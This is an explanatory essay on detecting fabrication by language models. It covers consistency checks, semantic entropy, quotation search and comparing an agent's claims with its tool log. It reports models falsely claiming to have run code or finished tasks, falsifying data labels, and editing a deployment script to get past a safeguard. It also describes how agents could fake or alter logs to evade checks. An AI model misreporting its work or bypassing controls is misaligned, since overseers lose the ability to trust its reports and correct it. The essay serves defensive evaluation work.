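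In an early study, *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had four models write short encyclopedia entries. For each sentence, a program extracted a fact and blanked out its last part, as in "He; was born; __". The model then wrote the sentence again from the preceding text and the incomplete fact. A second model explained whether the two versions conflicted, then answered yes or no. In one example, ChatGPT first wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955, then that he was born in 1960. His Wikipedia page gave the year as 1957, so both versions were wrong.

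ChatGPT's two versions of a sentence contradicted each other in 17.7% of cases, and GPT-4's did in 15.7%. Annotators could not settle 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions using Wikipedia or a web search, so a lookup would have missed them. But checking an entry took 79 times as many tokens as writing it, which took 259 on average, because every sentence needed its own calls and most calls repeated the text before that sentence.

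The 17.7% refers to contradictions between two versions written for the same place in ChatGPT's text, and a reader would have seen only the first. The rate within finished texts is probably lower, since a model can take account of its earlier sentences when it writes a later one.

Models can now check a whole document in a single call, without splitting it into claims. Researchers test this on ContraDoc, a set of 891 news articles, encyclopedia entries and stories averaging about 38 sentences, 449 of which contain a planted contradiction. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on the set. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including one from Perplexity that returns only a verdict and a probability.

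| Model | Contradictions missed | Documents without one that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 21% | about 30% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 31% | 13% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 45% | 5% |

GPT-6 Sol missed more contradictions than GPT-4o but raised far fewer false alarms. It can probably do better, because Liu and colleagues asked only for a verdict, and Mündler and colleagues had found that models did best when they explained first. Across the two contradiction datasets that Liu and colleagues used, GPT-6 Sol cost about a quarter of a cent per text, and Perplexity's model cost less than a hundredth of that.

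False alarms would still be a problem if contradictions were rare. If 50 of 1,000 reports contained one, GPT-6 Sol would flag about 35 of those 50 at these rates and wrongly flag about 124 of the other 950, so only 22% of its flags would be correct.

GPT-6 Sol's detection rate also depended on the type of contradiction. It found 90% of the contradictions involving numbers or negation, but only 40% of those involving perspective or emotion. It found 93% of those made by inserting a new sentence and 53% of those made by replacing an existing one. According to *LegalWiz* (2025), ContraDoc's trained human annotators also overlooked many contradictions in long documents.

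False alarms are easier to dismiss if the checker requires the model to return the conflicting sentences along with its verdict. A reviewer who sees the sentences can often find an innocent explanation. A company with 40 employees in one paragraph and 55 in another may have grown in between, and the two patients who withdrew may have stopped taking the drug but still "completed" the trial by returning the last questionnaire. The program by Tan, Zhang and colleagues also deletes the sentences the model names, queries it again, and repeats until the model finds nothing more. A final call then filters the list.

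### Repeated answers to one question

Many fabrications don't contradict anything else in the text, but a checker with access to the model can ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes. Models usually generate text partly at random, so a made-up detail may differ between answers.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul and colleagues, 2023) checks an answer by generating more answers to the same prompt and comparing them with the original. A detail that few of the other answers support gets a high suspicion score. In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) ran it with the recommended 20 extra answers per question, which took about 13 seconds with a small model.

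Semantic entropy, another method from 2023, measures how widely the answers are spread across different meanings:

1. Ask the question N times, for example ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. In the original method, two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1957" and "He was born in 1957" form one group.
3. Calculate each group's share of the answers, p.
4. Multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add up the results and change the sign. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, write this as −Σ p log p.

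Suppose six of ten answers give the year as 1957, three as 1955 and one as 1960. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The checker flags any question whose entropy is above a chosen threshold. This requires generating ten answers and comparing up to 45 pairs to group them.

Disagreement between samples suggests that an output may be wrong but doesn't prove it. If one sample answers "1957" and another "1955", at least one is wrong, but the one the user received may be correct. In Mündler and colleagues' study, both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. One of the two was true in the other 36.9%, so a system that deleted the original sentence whenever a second version disagreed would have deleted some true statements.

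Sometimes both answers are true because the question is ambiguous. A model asked who played Batman might name Michael Keaton the first time and Christian Bale the second.

### Linked questions

A checker with access to the model can also ask it different questions whose answers must fit a known logical relation. The simplest example is a question and its negation. If the model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60%, it must put the chance of no rain at 40% to be consistent.

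Other rules involve multiplication. Let A be "the party wins the election" and B be "the party raises taxes next year". Suppose a forecasting model, asked separately, gives these probabilities:

- P(A) = 0.6
- P(B given A) = 0.7
- P(A and B) = 0.3

For both to happen, the party must first win and then raise taxes, so P(A and B) must be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The three answers can't all be right, though any one of them could be.

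If the model had to accept bets at its own odds, someone could make three bets and profit by the size of the error, $0.12, whatever happened. They would buy from the model, for $0.30, a ticket that pays $1 if both A and B happen. They would also sell it two tickets: one for $0.70 that pays $1 if both happen and refunds the price if A doesn't, and one for $0.42 that pays $0.70 if A happens.

| Outcome | "A and B" ticket | "B given A" ticket | "A" ticket | Total |
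|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doesn't happen | −$0.30 | $0 | +$0.42 | +$0.12 |
| A happens, B doesn't | −$0.30 | +$0.70 | −$0.28 | +$0.12 |
| Both happen | +$0.70 | −$0.30 | −$0.28 | +$0.12 |

The guaranteed profit is the gap between 0.42 and 0.30.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten tests of this kind. They took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, had a language model write the linked questions, and used another model call to confirm that the link held. They then asked the forecaster each question separately. The negation test takes two forecasts, the multiplication test three, and some others four.

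The score for each set of answers was the profit a trader could guarantee in a market where prices move as the trader buys. A set failed if the profit was at least 0.01, about what a forecaster would lose by giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. The score rises more steeply near certainty. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by 10 points, but the same formula gives a profit of 0.057.

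The table shows four of the ten tests. Forecasting error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A correlation near 1 means the forecasters with the worst inconsistencies also made the largest errors.

| Test | Rule | Failures by OpenAI's o1-mini (site questions) | Correlation with error (site questions) | Correlation with error (news questions) |
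|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | if A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Multiplication | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

Results on the multiplication test tracked accuracy well, but on the news questions, better results on the negation test went with lower accuracy. One weakness of the negation test is that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes it. The same forecaster fails the multiplication test, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

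The high correlations are across forecasters, so they can help someone choose between models but don't show which individual forecasts are wrong. Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited set of forecasters and acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Scores on MMLU, a general exam for language models, also correlated with forecasting accuracy, at 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

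Inconsistency isn't evidence of fabrication either, because people also give inconsistent probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites research in which people's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to about 100%, but their probabilities for three or more possibilities that covered every case added up to more than 100%.

A badly written question can cause a false alarm. If the second question about the election had left out "given that the party wins", the model's answer of 0.7 would be P(B), and the three answers would be consistent. Two events with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 must both occur with probability at least 0.3, which is the answer the model gave.

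Models do better on some tests of this kind. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two tests that compare possible outcomes of the same event, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other. Keeping the outcomes of one event consistent may be easier than keeping answers to separately worded questions consistent.

Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's forecasts with the consistent ones that a trader would bet on. This improved results on the tests they had corrected for, but didn't reliably improve results on other tests or accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) addresses conflicts such as rating a candidate more likely to win by at least 5% than by at least 1%. Its method examines the model's reasoning on all the linked questions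 before reconciling the forecasts, and it improved both consistency and accuracy. It may have worked better because the reasoning can show which forecast to change, which is impossible to tell from the numbers alone.

Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 failed even simple consistency tests such as negation. Game-playing programs can also be tested for consistency. A chess program may play better than any human, but it should still give a position and its mirror image the same value if neither side can castle.

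### The same mistake every time

The main objection to comparing answers is that a model can make the same mistake every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They asked each question once with randomness turned off and 15 times with it on, and counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the remaining errors. For example, if a model makes 30 varying errors and 10 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 10 of each, the self-consistent share rises from 25% to 50%.

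Semantic entropy couldn't detect self-consistent errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues measured how often a method ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on varying errors but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This follows largely from the definition, since sixteen matching answers have almost no entropy. Some scores fell below 0.5 because the model's answers varied more on some questions it got right. But methods that don't compare samples, including classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, also did worse on self-consistent errors.

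These were small or old models, and there is less evidence on how the share changes in current models. Pawar and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.4 on seven sets of questions. Depending on the set, 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations had all their sampled answers in one group, which makes the entropy zero. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 on the same scale from chance to perfect.

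Some of these failures may come from how the answers were grouped. Pawar and colleagues grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and two answers with different figures can have very similar embeddings. On summaries of financial texts, semantic entropy scored 0.49 with GPT-5.4, while a related measure that uses the degree of similarity between answers scored 0.75. The answers must therefore have differed in ways that the grouping did not capture.

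Rewording the question exposes some of the errors that repetition misses. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that two small models had answered wrongly and tried ten rewordings of each, along with different instructions and settings. The models got 62% of the questions right at least once and stayed wrong, without expressing doubt, on 36%. The wrong answers to a question in that 36% didn't have to match each other, so the group is broader than self-consistent errors.

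When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the share it kept getting wrong without expressing doubt fell from 36% to 4%. For another 32%, the model never gave the right answer but expressed uncertainty at least once. Like the "unknown" option in a schema, this way to decline removed many confident inventions. Seven detectors that rely on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the remaining 4%.

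A second model can help because it often makes different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues fed one model's answers to a second model and trained a classifier on the second model's internal activity. Adding this classifier's score to that of a classifier trained on the first model improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models. A classifier's score is still only a warning sign, and the method needs open access to the second model.

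### Nearby questions

A checker can also ask about facts connected to the answer. Suppose a model always gives an engineer's birth year as 1952, so repeating the question won't expose an error. If it also gives the retirement year as 2011 and the age at retirement as 61, the three answers can't all be true. The checker should ask these questions in separate conversations, so that the model can't calculate a matching age from its earlier answers.

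Gupta and colleagues' method, ConFactCheck, turns an answer into questions automatically:

1. A program picks out the names, dates and numbers in the answer.
2. A small model writes a question for each one.
3. The original model, or another, answers each question with little randomness.
4. A judge model compares the new answers with the original text.
5. For answers that match, a statistical test checks whether the model gave its chosen words much higher probabilities than the alternatives.

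If the original answer lists 1978, 1986 and 2006 as the years Argentina won the World Cup, the program prompts the model with the question "In which years did Argentina win the World Cup?" The new answer may list 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the mismatch exposes the error.

ConFactCheck needed an average of 3.8 model calls per question, while SelfCheckGPT needed 20 samples. The best version of SelfCheckGPT was more accurate in four of eight comparisons, ConFactCheck in three, and they tied in one. Some of the small model's questions were too vague to answer, such as "Who was the building named after?" In one case, ConFactCheck flagged an answer that the benchmark had marked correct. The answer named the right building, the Eisenhower Executive Office Building in Washington, but dated its construction to 1952 instead of 1871–1888.

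Most of ConFactCheck's questions ask for the same fact in other words, so a model with a self-consistent error may repeat it. Gupta and colleagues did not separately measure how their method performed on such errors.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, looked at facts further from the original question. They began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. They then tested whether knowledge of related facts predicted which answers would survive. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for its neighbours. If a model is always right on the main question and right 90%, 80% and 30% of the time on three neighbours, the score is

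1 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3)^(1/3) = 0.6.

Under pressure from other agents, a Qwen3 reasoning model's accuracy fell by 11.3% on the 35% of questions whose answers had the highest scores and by 22.6% on the 35% with the lowest.

This only indirectly supports using neighbouring questions to catch fabrications. The main comparison covered only questions that the models had initially answered correctly, so it doesn't show that the score would expose a false answer that a model gives consistently. The score also depends on looking up the correct answers to the neighbouring questions, about eight for each fact. With 30 samples for the main question and 10 for each neighbouring question, testing one fact takes more than 100 answers.

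## Checks against the input and the activity log

Comparing a model's answers with each other won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. But the mistake can still contradict a record that the model didn't write, such as the user's document, the list of tools it can use or the log of its commands.

| Claim in the output | Record | The claim is false if |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation from a contract | The text of the contract | The words don't occur in it |
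| "See page 64" | The page count | The contract has 60 pages |
| "Row 214 has the highest dose" | The spreadsheet | It has 180 rows |
| "I ran the test suite" | The tool log | It contains no test run |
| "I executed this code" | The list of tools | No tool on it can run code |

### Quotations and page numbers

A program can check a quotation in four steps:

1. Find the words that the output presents as a quotation from the document.
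2. Put the quotation and the document into the same form, with one style of quotation mark and single spaces, and rejoin any words that a line break has split.
3. Divide the quotation wherever an ellipsis marks missing words.
4. Search the document for each piece, in order. If a piece is missing, the quotation is wrong.

Without the second step, the search would reject many genuine quotations. A PDF may store "head-" at the end of one line and "aches" at the start of the next, so a search for "headaches" finds nothing. On scanned pages, the program that converts the image to text can also misread "modern" as "modem". A search that allows a few wrong letters avoids these false alarms, but it may also accept "insignificant" where the document has "significant".

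The pass probability depends mostly on length. A document of 30,000 words contains at most 29,993 different eight-word sequences, a tiny fraction of those that English allows, so an invented eight-word sentence will almost never match one. But a two-word phrase such as "the patients" occurs in nearly every trial report, and some longer sentences are also easy to guess, such as "The authors declare no conflicts of interest."

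Genuine quotations can mislead too. If a report on the drug trial reads "We found no evidence that the drug reduced headaches", a model can quote only "the drug reduced headaches" and pass the check.

Checking only that a cited page exists is a weak test, since any invented number from 1 to 60 passes for a 60-page contract. The test is much stronger if the quotation must also appear on the cited page, because a random page then passes about one time in 60. The checker has to know which page numbering the output uses. A 12-page article may run from page 1187 to 1198 of its journal, and a program that counted the pages in the file would reject a correct reference to page 1190.

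The search cannot check a paraphrase, because there are no exact words to look for. A developer can instead require the model to give a word-for-word quotation beside each claim. The program can then confirm that the quotation exists, but a person or another model has to judge whether it supports the claim.

### Planted errors and the "telepathic squirrel"

The study that produced the "telepathic squirrel" shows how much a plain search can do. Parekh and colleagues planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim (with "robust" changed to "fragile", for instance), and an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They then gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro links to 60 of the papers and asked it to find the errors.

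| Papers in each batch | Planted errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 3 or 7 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the batches of eight, the model returned complete tables, with a page number, the supposed original wording and an explanation for each finding. But the tables listed phrases such as "quantum-powered toaster" and "flying pancake", which appear in none of the papers. Parekh and colleagues write that someone who receives these audits has "no available signal" to tell them from the successful ones.

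This is true only for a reader who has just the tables, where the invented findings look just like the real ones. With the papers, a reader can catch them by text search, which finds "dolphin choir" but not "telepathic squirrel". Parekh and colleagues recommend this check later in their own paper, and note that it would have rejected the invented findings automatically.

The search tests only what the model reports, so it would still miss the 140 planted errors that the model overlooked in the large batches, and an empty table would pass. It would also accept lucky guesses. "Dolphin choir" was the absurd phrase in 37 of the 60 papers, so a model that had seen it a few times could report it for every paper without reading any of them, and 62% of those findings would pass.

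A search also can't show whether the words it finds are an error. In one paper that the model checked on its own, it reported six errors, none of which the researchers had planted. The researchers did not establish whether the model had invented these errors or the original paper contained them. If the reported phrases appear in the paper, a search would accept all six. Testing the "original wording" column would require a clean copy of each paper, because the planted errors had replaced that wording.

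In one case the search would discard a partly correct finding. The model reported "disco dance" at the place where the researchers had planted "volcano dance".

The cause of the collapse is uncertain. The large batches had only one more paper than the batch of seven, in which the model found 15 of 21 errors, so batch size alone probably doesn't explain it. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that the model had to fetch every paper from a link and that failed downloads could have produced the same results. They also tested only one model, once per batch. A log of the downloads would have helped settle the question. If a paper never reached the model, everything the model reported about it was invented, including any guess that happened to match.

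### Claims about actions

When a model works as an agent, its final message usually describes what it did, and a program can compare that description with the tool log. Suppose an agent is repairing a program that calculates drug doses (the example is invented):

| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Run the test suite | 45 passed, 3 failed |
| 10:09 | Edit the dose calculation | File saved |
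| 10:11 | Send the final message | "I fixed the calculation and reran the tests, and all 48 passed." |

A check that looked only for a test run would accept this message, because the log contains one. The checker should require a run after the last edit and compare the reported result with the logged one. The agent didn't run the tests a second time, so the message is false. If it had written only "all 48 tests pass", the statement might be true, since the edit may have worked. In that case, the checker could establish from the log that the agent had no basis for the claim, but not that the claim was false.

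If the model has no tool for running code, the checker doesn't even need a log. Any statement that the model executed a program is false. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so, sometimes on a laptop outside the chat, and defended these claims when challenged. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions and reported finishing tasks that it hadn't finished. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

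The program has to recognise which statements claim that the model used a tool. "I ran the numbers" may only mean that the model did a sum in its reasoning, and "I checked the contract" may mean that it reread text it already had. Treating such phrases as claims of tool use would cause false alarms.

OpenAI measures false claims by giving models tasks in which they should admit failure. Some are coding tasks that the model can't complete, for example because it has no network access. Others require web browsing, but the browsing tool is broken. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from the August 2025 card, and those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025).

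| Model | Deceptive responses, coding | Deceptive responses, broken browsing tool |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17.6% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.6% | 9.1% |

Not all of these responses were false claims about actions. In some coding tasks, the request didn't match the existing code, and GPT-5.2 tried to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI calls this unintended but arguably benign, because the model was making an honest attempt.

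The rate has not fallen steadily since then. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety lab Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the next change, an improvement, in tests of whether models falsely report completed actions, access to tools, or verification. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra.

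Anthropic's models appear to have improved as well. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists large reductions in invented inputs and in misleading claims about the model's own actions.

OpenAI chose its test tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the rates in ordinary use are much lower. In real ChatGPT traffic, its monitors marked 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses as deceptive, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. The marked responses include false claims about tools, invented citations, and answers that sounded more confident than the model's reasoning, so checking the activity log could expose only some of them. The monitors read the model's reasoning and may have missed deception that left no trace there.

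For Astra, the closest figure comes from 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI reconstructed from its staff's work. A monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.6% of them, compared with 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Exaggerated claims of success are a typical example, but the category is broader.

A log check is also less useful when the problem is an omission. If every search returned an error and the model writes "according to the page I opened", the log shows that the claim is false. If the model instead answers from memory without mentioning the failed searches, it may mislead the user, but nothing it wrote contradicts the log.

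### Questions with the input removed

A developer can also measure fabrication by removing the input and asking about it anyway. OpenAI did this by deleting all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. A model that gives a substantive answer is then describing a chart it never received, so the grader doesn't need to know the correct answer.

In the August 2025 card, OpenAI reported deceptive responses on 87% of these questions for o3 and 9% for GPT-5. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay written by Claude, gives o3's unrounded figure as 86.7%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them, so the test resembled its training.

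The improvement did not last. In December 2025 OpenAI published two versions of the test, which differed in how strictly the prompt specified the form of the answer.

| Model | Answered, lenient format | Answered, strict format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 88.8% |

Some of the strict prompts told the model to output only an integer, which didn't allow it to report that the image was missing. GPT-5.2 usually followed the instruction and invented a number, much as GPT-5.5 invented reactions when a schema required them. The format was only part of the cause, since GPT-5.2 also did worse than its predecessor with the lenient prompts. The increase from GPT-5's 9% to GPT-5.1's 34% is harder to interpret because the August card counts responses that a grader classified as deceptive, while the December card describes measuring whether the model attempted an answer.

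These are the newest figures in OpenAI's cards, though several generations of models have followed. The deception sections of the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the later cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra report other tests. Astra's results with the unavailable search tool suggest that it is better at admitting that a resource is missing, but they don't show how it would respond to a missing image.

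A correct answer doesn't prove that the model saw the image. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a Stanford study in which models answered visual questions without receiving any image. GPT-5.1 scored higher when the prompt gave no hint that the image was missing than when the researchers told it to guess. Apparently, a model can infer the right answer from the wording of the question and invent a description of the image to go with it. A grader who checks only correctness would mark such a response as a success.

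The same idea works as a check during ordinary use, because inputs often go missing by accident. Hetzscholdt's essay lists several ways this can happen without an error message. A PDF may be a scan with no readable text, the system may cut a long file short, or a link may lead to a login page. A system can log how much of each file reached the model. If the log shows that no text or image from a file arrived, any summary of its contents is a fabrication unless the user also supplied them some other way. If only the first 20 of 60 pages arrived, the model can't have read page 45. It might still quote that page correctly if the document is public and was in its training data, so the checker should search the text the model received as well as the original file.

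### What the log must record

A log entry proves that a command ran, but the command may have shown very little. An agent that writes its own tests can write ones that never fail, or a program that prints "48 passed" without testing anything. The log will match the agent's report in both cases. To detect this, someone has to inspect the tests or run a separate set that the agent can't change.

Checking the activity log can also fail to catch falsified data. In a simulated research task described in the GPT-6 Astra card, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. A log of a run with falsified labels would show that the model had entered labels, as it claimed, but not that they were false. Apollo doesn't treat Astra's low rate as strong evidence of honesty, partly because Astra often recognised that it might be in a test.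 At maximum effort, its reasoning mentioned this in about half of the samples.

The log should contain the results as the tools returned them, not the agent's account of them. If the log records only that a test suite ran, the agent can report no failures when there were three, and a checker won't detect it. Even when the log contains full results, the agent can report them selectively. If it runs an experiment ten times and describes only the best run, every number in its report will match the log. A checker can count the runs, but it can't show that the report is false unless the agent claimed to have run the experiment only once.

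An agent that can write to the log can also add a test run that never happened or delete one that failed. There is some evidence that current models will alter controls that block them. When a safeguard in one simulated coding task stopped GPT-6 Astra from deploying code from an unreviewed branch, the model edited the deployment script to allow an exception. Such serious misbehaviour was rare, flagged 34 times in the 54,218 tasks, but these are the cases in which a log is supposed to be reliable.

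The program that passes commands to the tools should therefore write the log and store it where the agent can't access it. It can also give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous hash. Changing or deleting an old entry then makes every later hash incorrect. An agent with full access could recalculate them all, so the system must keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else.

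The log also has to cover every agent that did the work. An agent may hand the tests to a second agent and then correctly report that they passed. If the second agent's commands are in a separate log, a checker that reads only the first agent's log will reject a true statement.

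## How much fabrication the checks catch

A check's catch rate is the share of all fabricated outputs that it flags. It depends on how many fabrications contain anything to test, and on how many of those break the rule:

catch rate = coverage × chance that a covered fabrication breaks the constraint.

Suppose a model invents 1,000 trial summaries, and 270 of them report an average for a group of 28 people. GRIM, the whole-number test for averages, rejects 72% of averages invented at random for a group of that size, so it flags about 194 summaries. It doesn't apply to the other 730, so its catch rate across all 1,000 is 19%.

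Published figures often give only the second factor, because researchers leave out whatever they can't test. Brown and Heathers found an impossible mean in 51% of the articles they could check with GRIM, which was 14% of the articles they started with. They were looking for errors rather than fabrication, but the same calculation applies to both. Researchers who evaluate a checking program also tend to plant errors that its rules cover, which makes coverage 100% by design.

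Measuring the share of fabrications that the checks catch requires a representative sample of fabrications, including those that nobody would otherwise notice. Counting rejected outputs is not enough. For example, reviewers for SOL-ExecBench rejected 14.5% of the AI-written kernels for exploits, but nobody knows how many exploits they missed, so their catch rate is unknown.

The combined catch rate of two checks depends on how much they overlap, so their separate rates can't just be added. If a sum check catches 32% of fabrications and a date check catches 18%, together they catch 50% if they never flag the same output, 44% if they are independent (1 − 0.68 × 0.82), and only 32% if the sum check flags everything the date check does. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system with several layers of checks and calculates what escapes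 it by multiplying the layers' miss rates. Like the formula for several constraints, this assumes independence, but checks can tend to miss the same fabrications. For example, a fabrication that contains no numbers or dates will get past both the sum check and the date check.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are fabricated, and the checks catch 30 of them with no false alarms. The other 970 outputs pass, and 70 of those are fabricated. About 7% of the outputs that pass are fabricated, compared with 10% before the checks.

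In general, if b is the share of outputs that are fabricated, c the catch rate and f the share of true outputs that the checks flag by mistake, the chance that an output is fabricated after passing is

b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

With no false alarms, this gives:

| Catch rate | 2% fabricated before the checks | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 9.1% | 47.4% |
| 30% | 1.4% | 7.2% | 41.2% |
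| 60% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

How far a passing output can be trusted therefore depends on the task as well as the check. OpenAI's monitors marked 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses in ordinary traffic as deceptive, but the same model answered 88.8% of questions about missing images when the prompt required a strict output format. If all of these responses counted as fabrications and a check caught 30% of them, 1.1% of the passing outputs would be fabricated in ordinary traffic and 85% in the image test.

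False alarms make flags much less reliable but hardly affect the reliability of passes. If the checks in the first example also flagged 5% of the true outputs, they would raise 45 false alarms in addition to catching the 30 fabrications, so only 40% of flags would be correct. The share of passing outputs that were fabricated would rise from 7.2% to 7.6%.

A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a program that flags 30% of outputs at random catches about 30% of fabrications. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a monitor that used fixed rules to withhold an AI agent's answer when a run looked suspicious. The monitor reduced wrong answers mainly by withholding many answers, and it did no better than withholding answers at random.

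### Retracted psychology papers

Crone tested whether statistical checks can separate fabricated research from legitimate research. Crone compared 70 psychology papers retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 control papers, generally from the same journals and years and with similar methods.

| Result | Retracted papers | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Means that passed GRIM | 98.0% | 98.5% |
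| Pairs of means and standard deviations that passed GRIMMER | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| Statistical tests with a minor error, according to statcheck | 5.87% | 9.27% |
| Statistical tests with an error that changed whether the result was significant | 0.87% | 1.77% |
| Median effect size | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The first four rows count individual results, so they are not catch rates for papers. Only 39 of the 70 retracted papers had data suitable for GRIM or GRIMMER. Across both groups, 11 papers contained an impossible mean. Even if all 11 had been retracted papers, GRIM would have caught only 16% of the retracted papers. The real figure was probably lower, because means in the control papers failed the check almost as often.

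Statcheck, which recalculates p-values, could read at least one result in 34 retracted papers and 195 controls. It found an error that changed whether a result was significant in 6 of those retracted papers (17.6%) and 49 of those controls (25.1%). Counting the papers it could not read, the rates were 9% for retracted papers and 13% for controls. In this sample, an error flagged by statcheck was a slight sign that a paper was legitimate.

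Crone suggests that fabricators may report their statistics carefully to avoid suspicion, or may choose p-values that suit their hypotheses. Many may also have invented or altered the data and let software calculate the results. The GRIM results fit this last explanation. If the fabricators had made up the means directly, about 28% would have passed in groups of 28 people and 75% in groups of 75. Instead, 98% passed, which suggests that they calculated nearly all their means from a list of numbers, real or not.

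The size of the reported effects better separated the retracted papers from the controls. Crone measured it with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by their standard deviation. Of the 36 retracted papers with enough data to compare with their own controls, 19 reported significantly larger effects (53% of those tested, or 27% of all 70 retracted papers). Crone did not run the same comparison on the controls, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. A large effect is only a warning sign, because some real effects are large.

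The papers seldom stated group sizes, so Crone had to infer them. For example, Crone counted an experiment with 50 people in four groups as having 12 in each, though at least one group must have been larger. A correct mean of 3.46 from a group of 13 would fail a check that assumed 12. Crone suggests that wrong sizes may have hidden some impossible means. In small groups, though, wrong sizes should more often make correct means fail, and few means failed.

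The larger limitation is that the fabricators were human. A language model that writes a table directly may make more arithmetic mistakes than a person with a spreadsheet, so these results can't be applied to models without further evidence. Crone's sample also contains only detected fabrications, and it probably leans towards the habits of one fabricator, the social psychologist Diederik Stapel, who invented data for 55 studies.

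Investigators can find more fabrication when they have the raw data. Mo and colleagues cite an audit by editors of *Anaesthesia*, who examined patient-level data from 153 submitted trials and judged that 44% contained false data. They also cite a test that used only published summaries of patients' characteristics at the start of a trial and flagged about 1.6% of 5,087 trials. The gap is consistent with much of the evidence of fabrication being lost in summaries, but it doesn't measure the benefit of raw data because the trials and thresholds were different.

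### AI-written results tables

The most direct evidence on AI-written research comes from Huang and colleagues. They had GPT-4o write 976 papers about language processing, with tables of results from experiments that never took place, and collected 1,012 recent papers by people. Their detector, TAB-AUDIT, combines several features of the tables:

- how predictable another language model finds the digits compared with the headings
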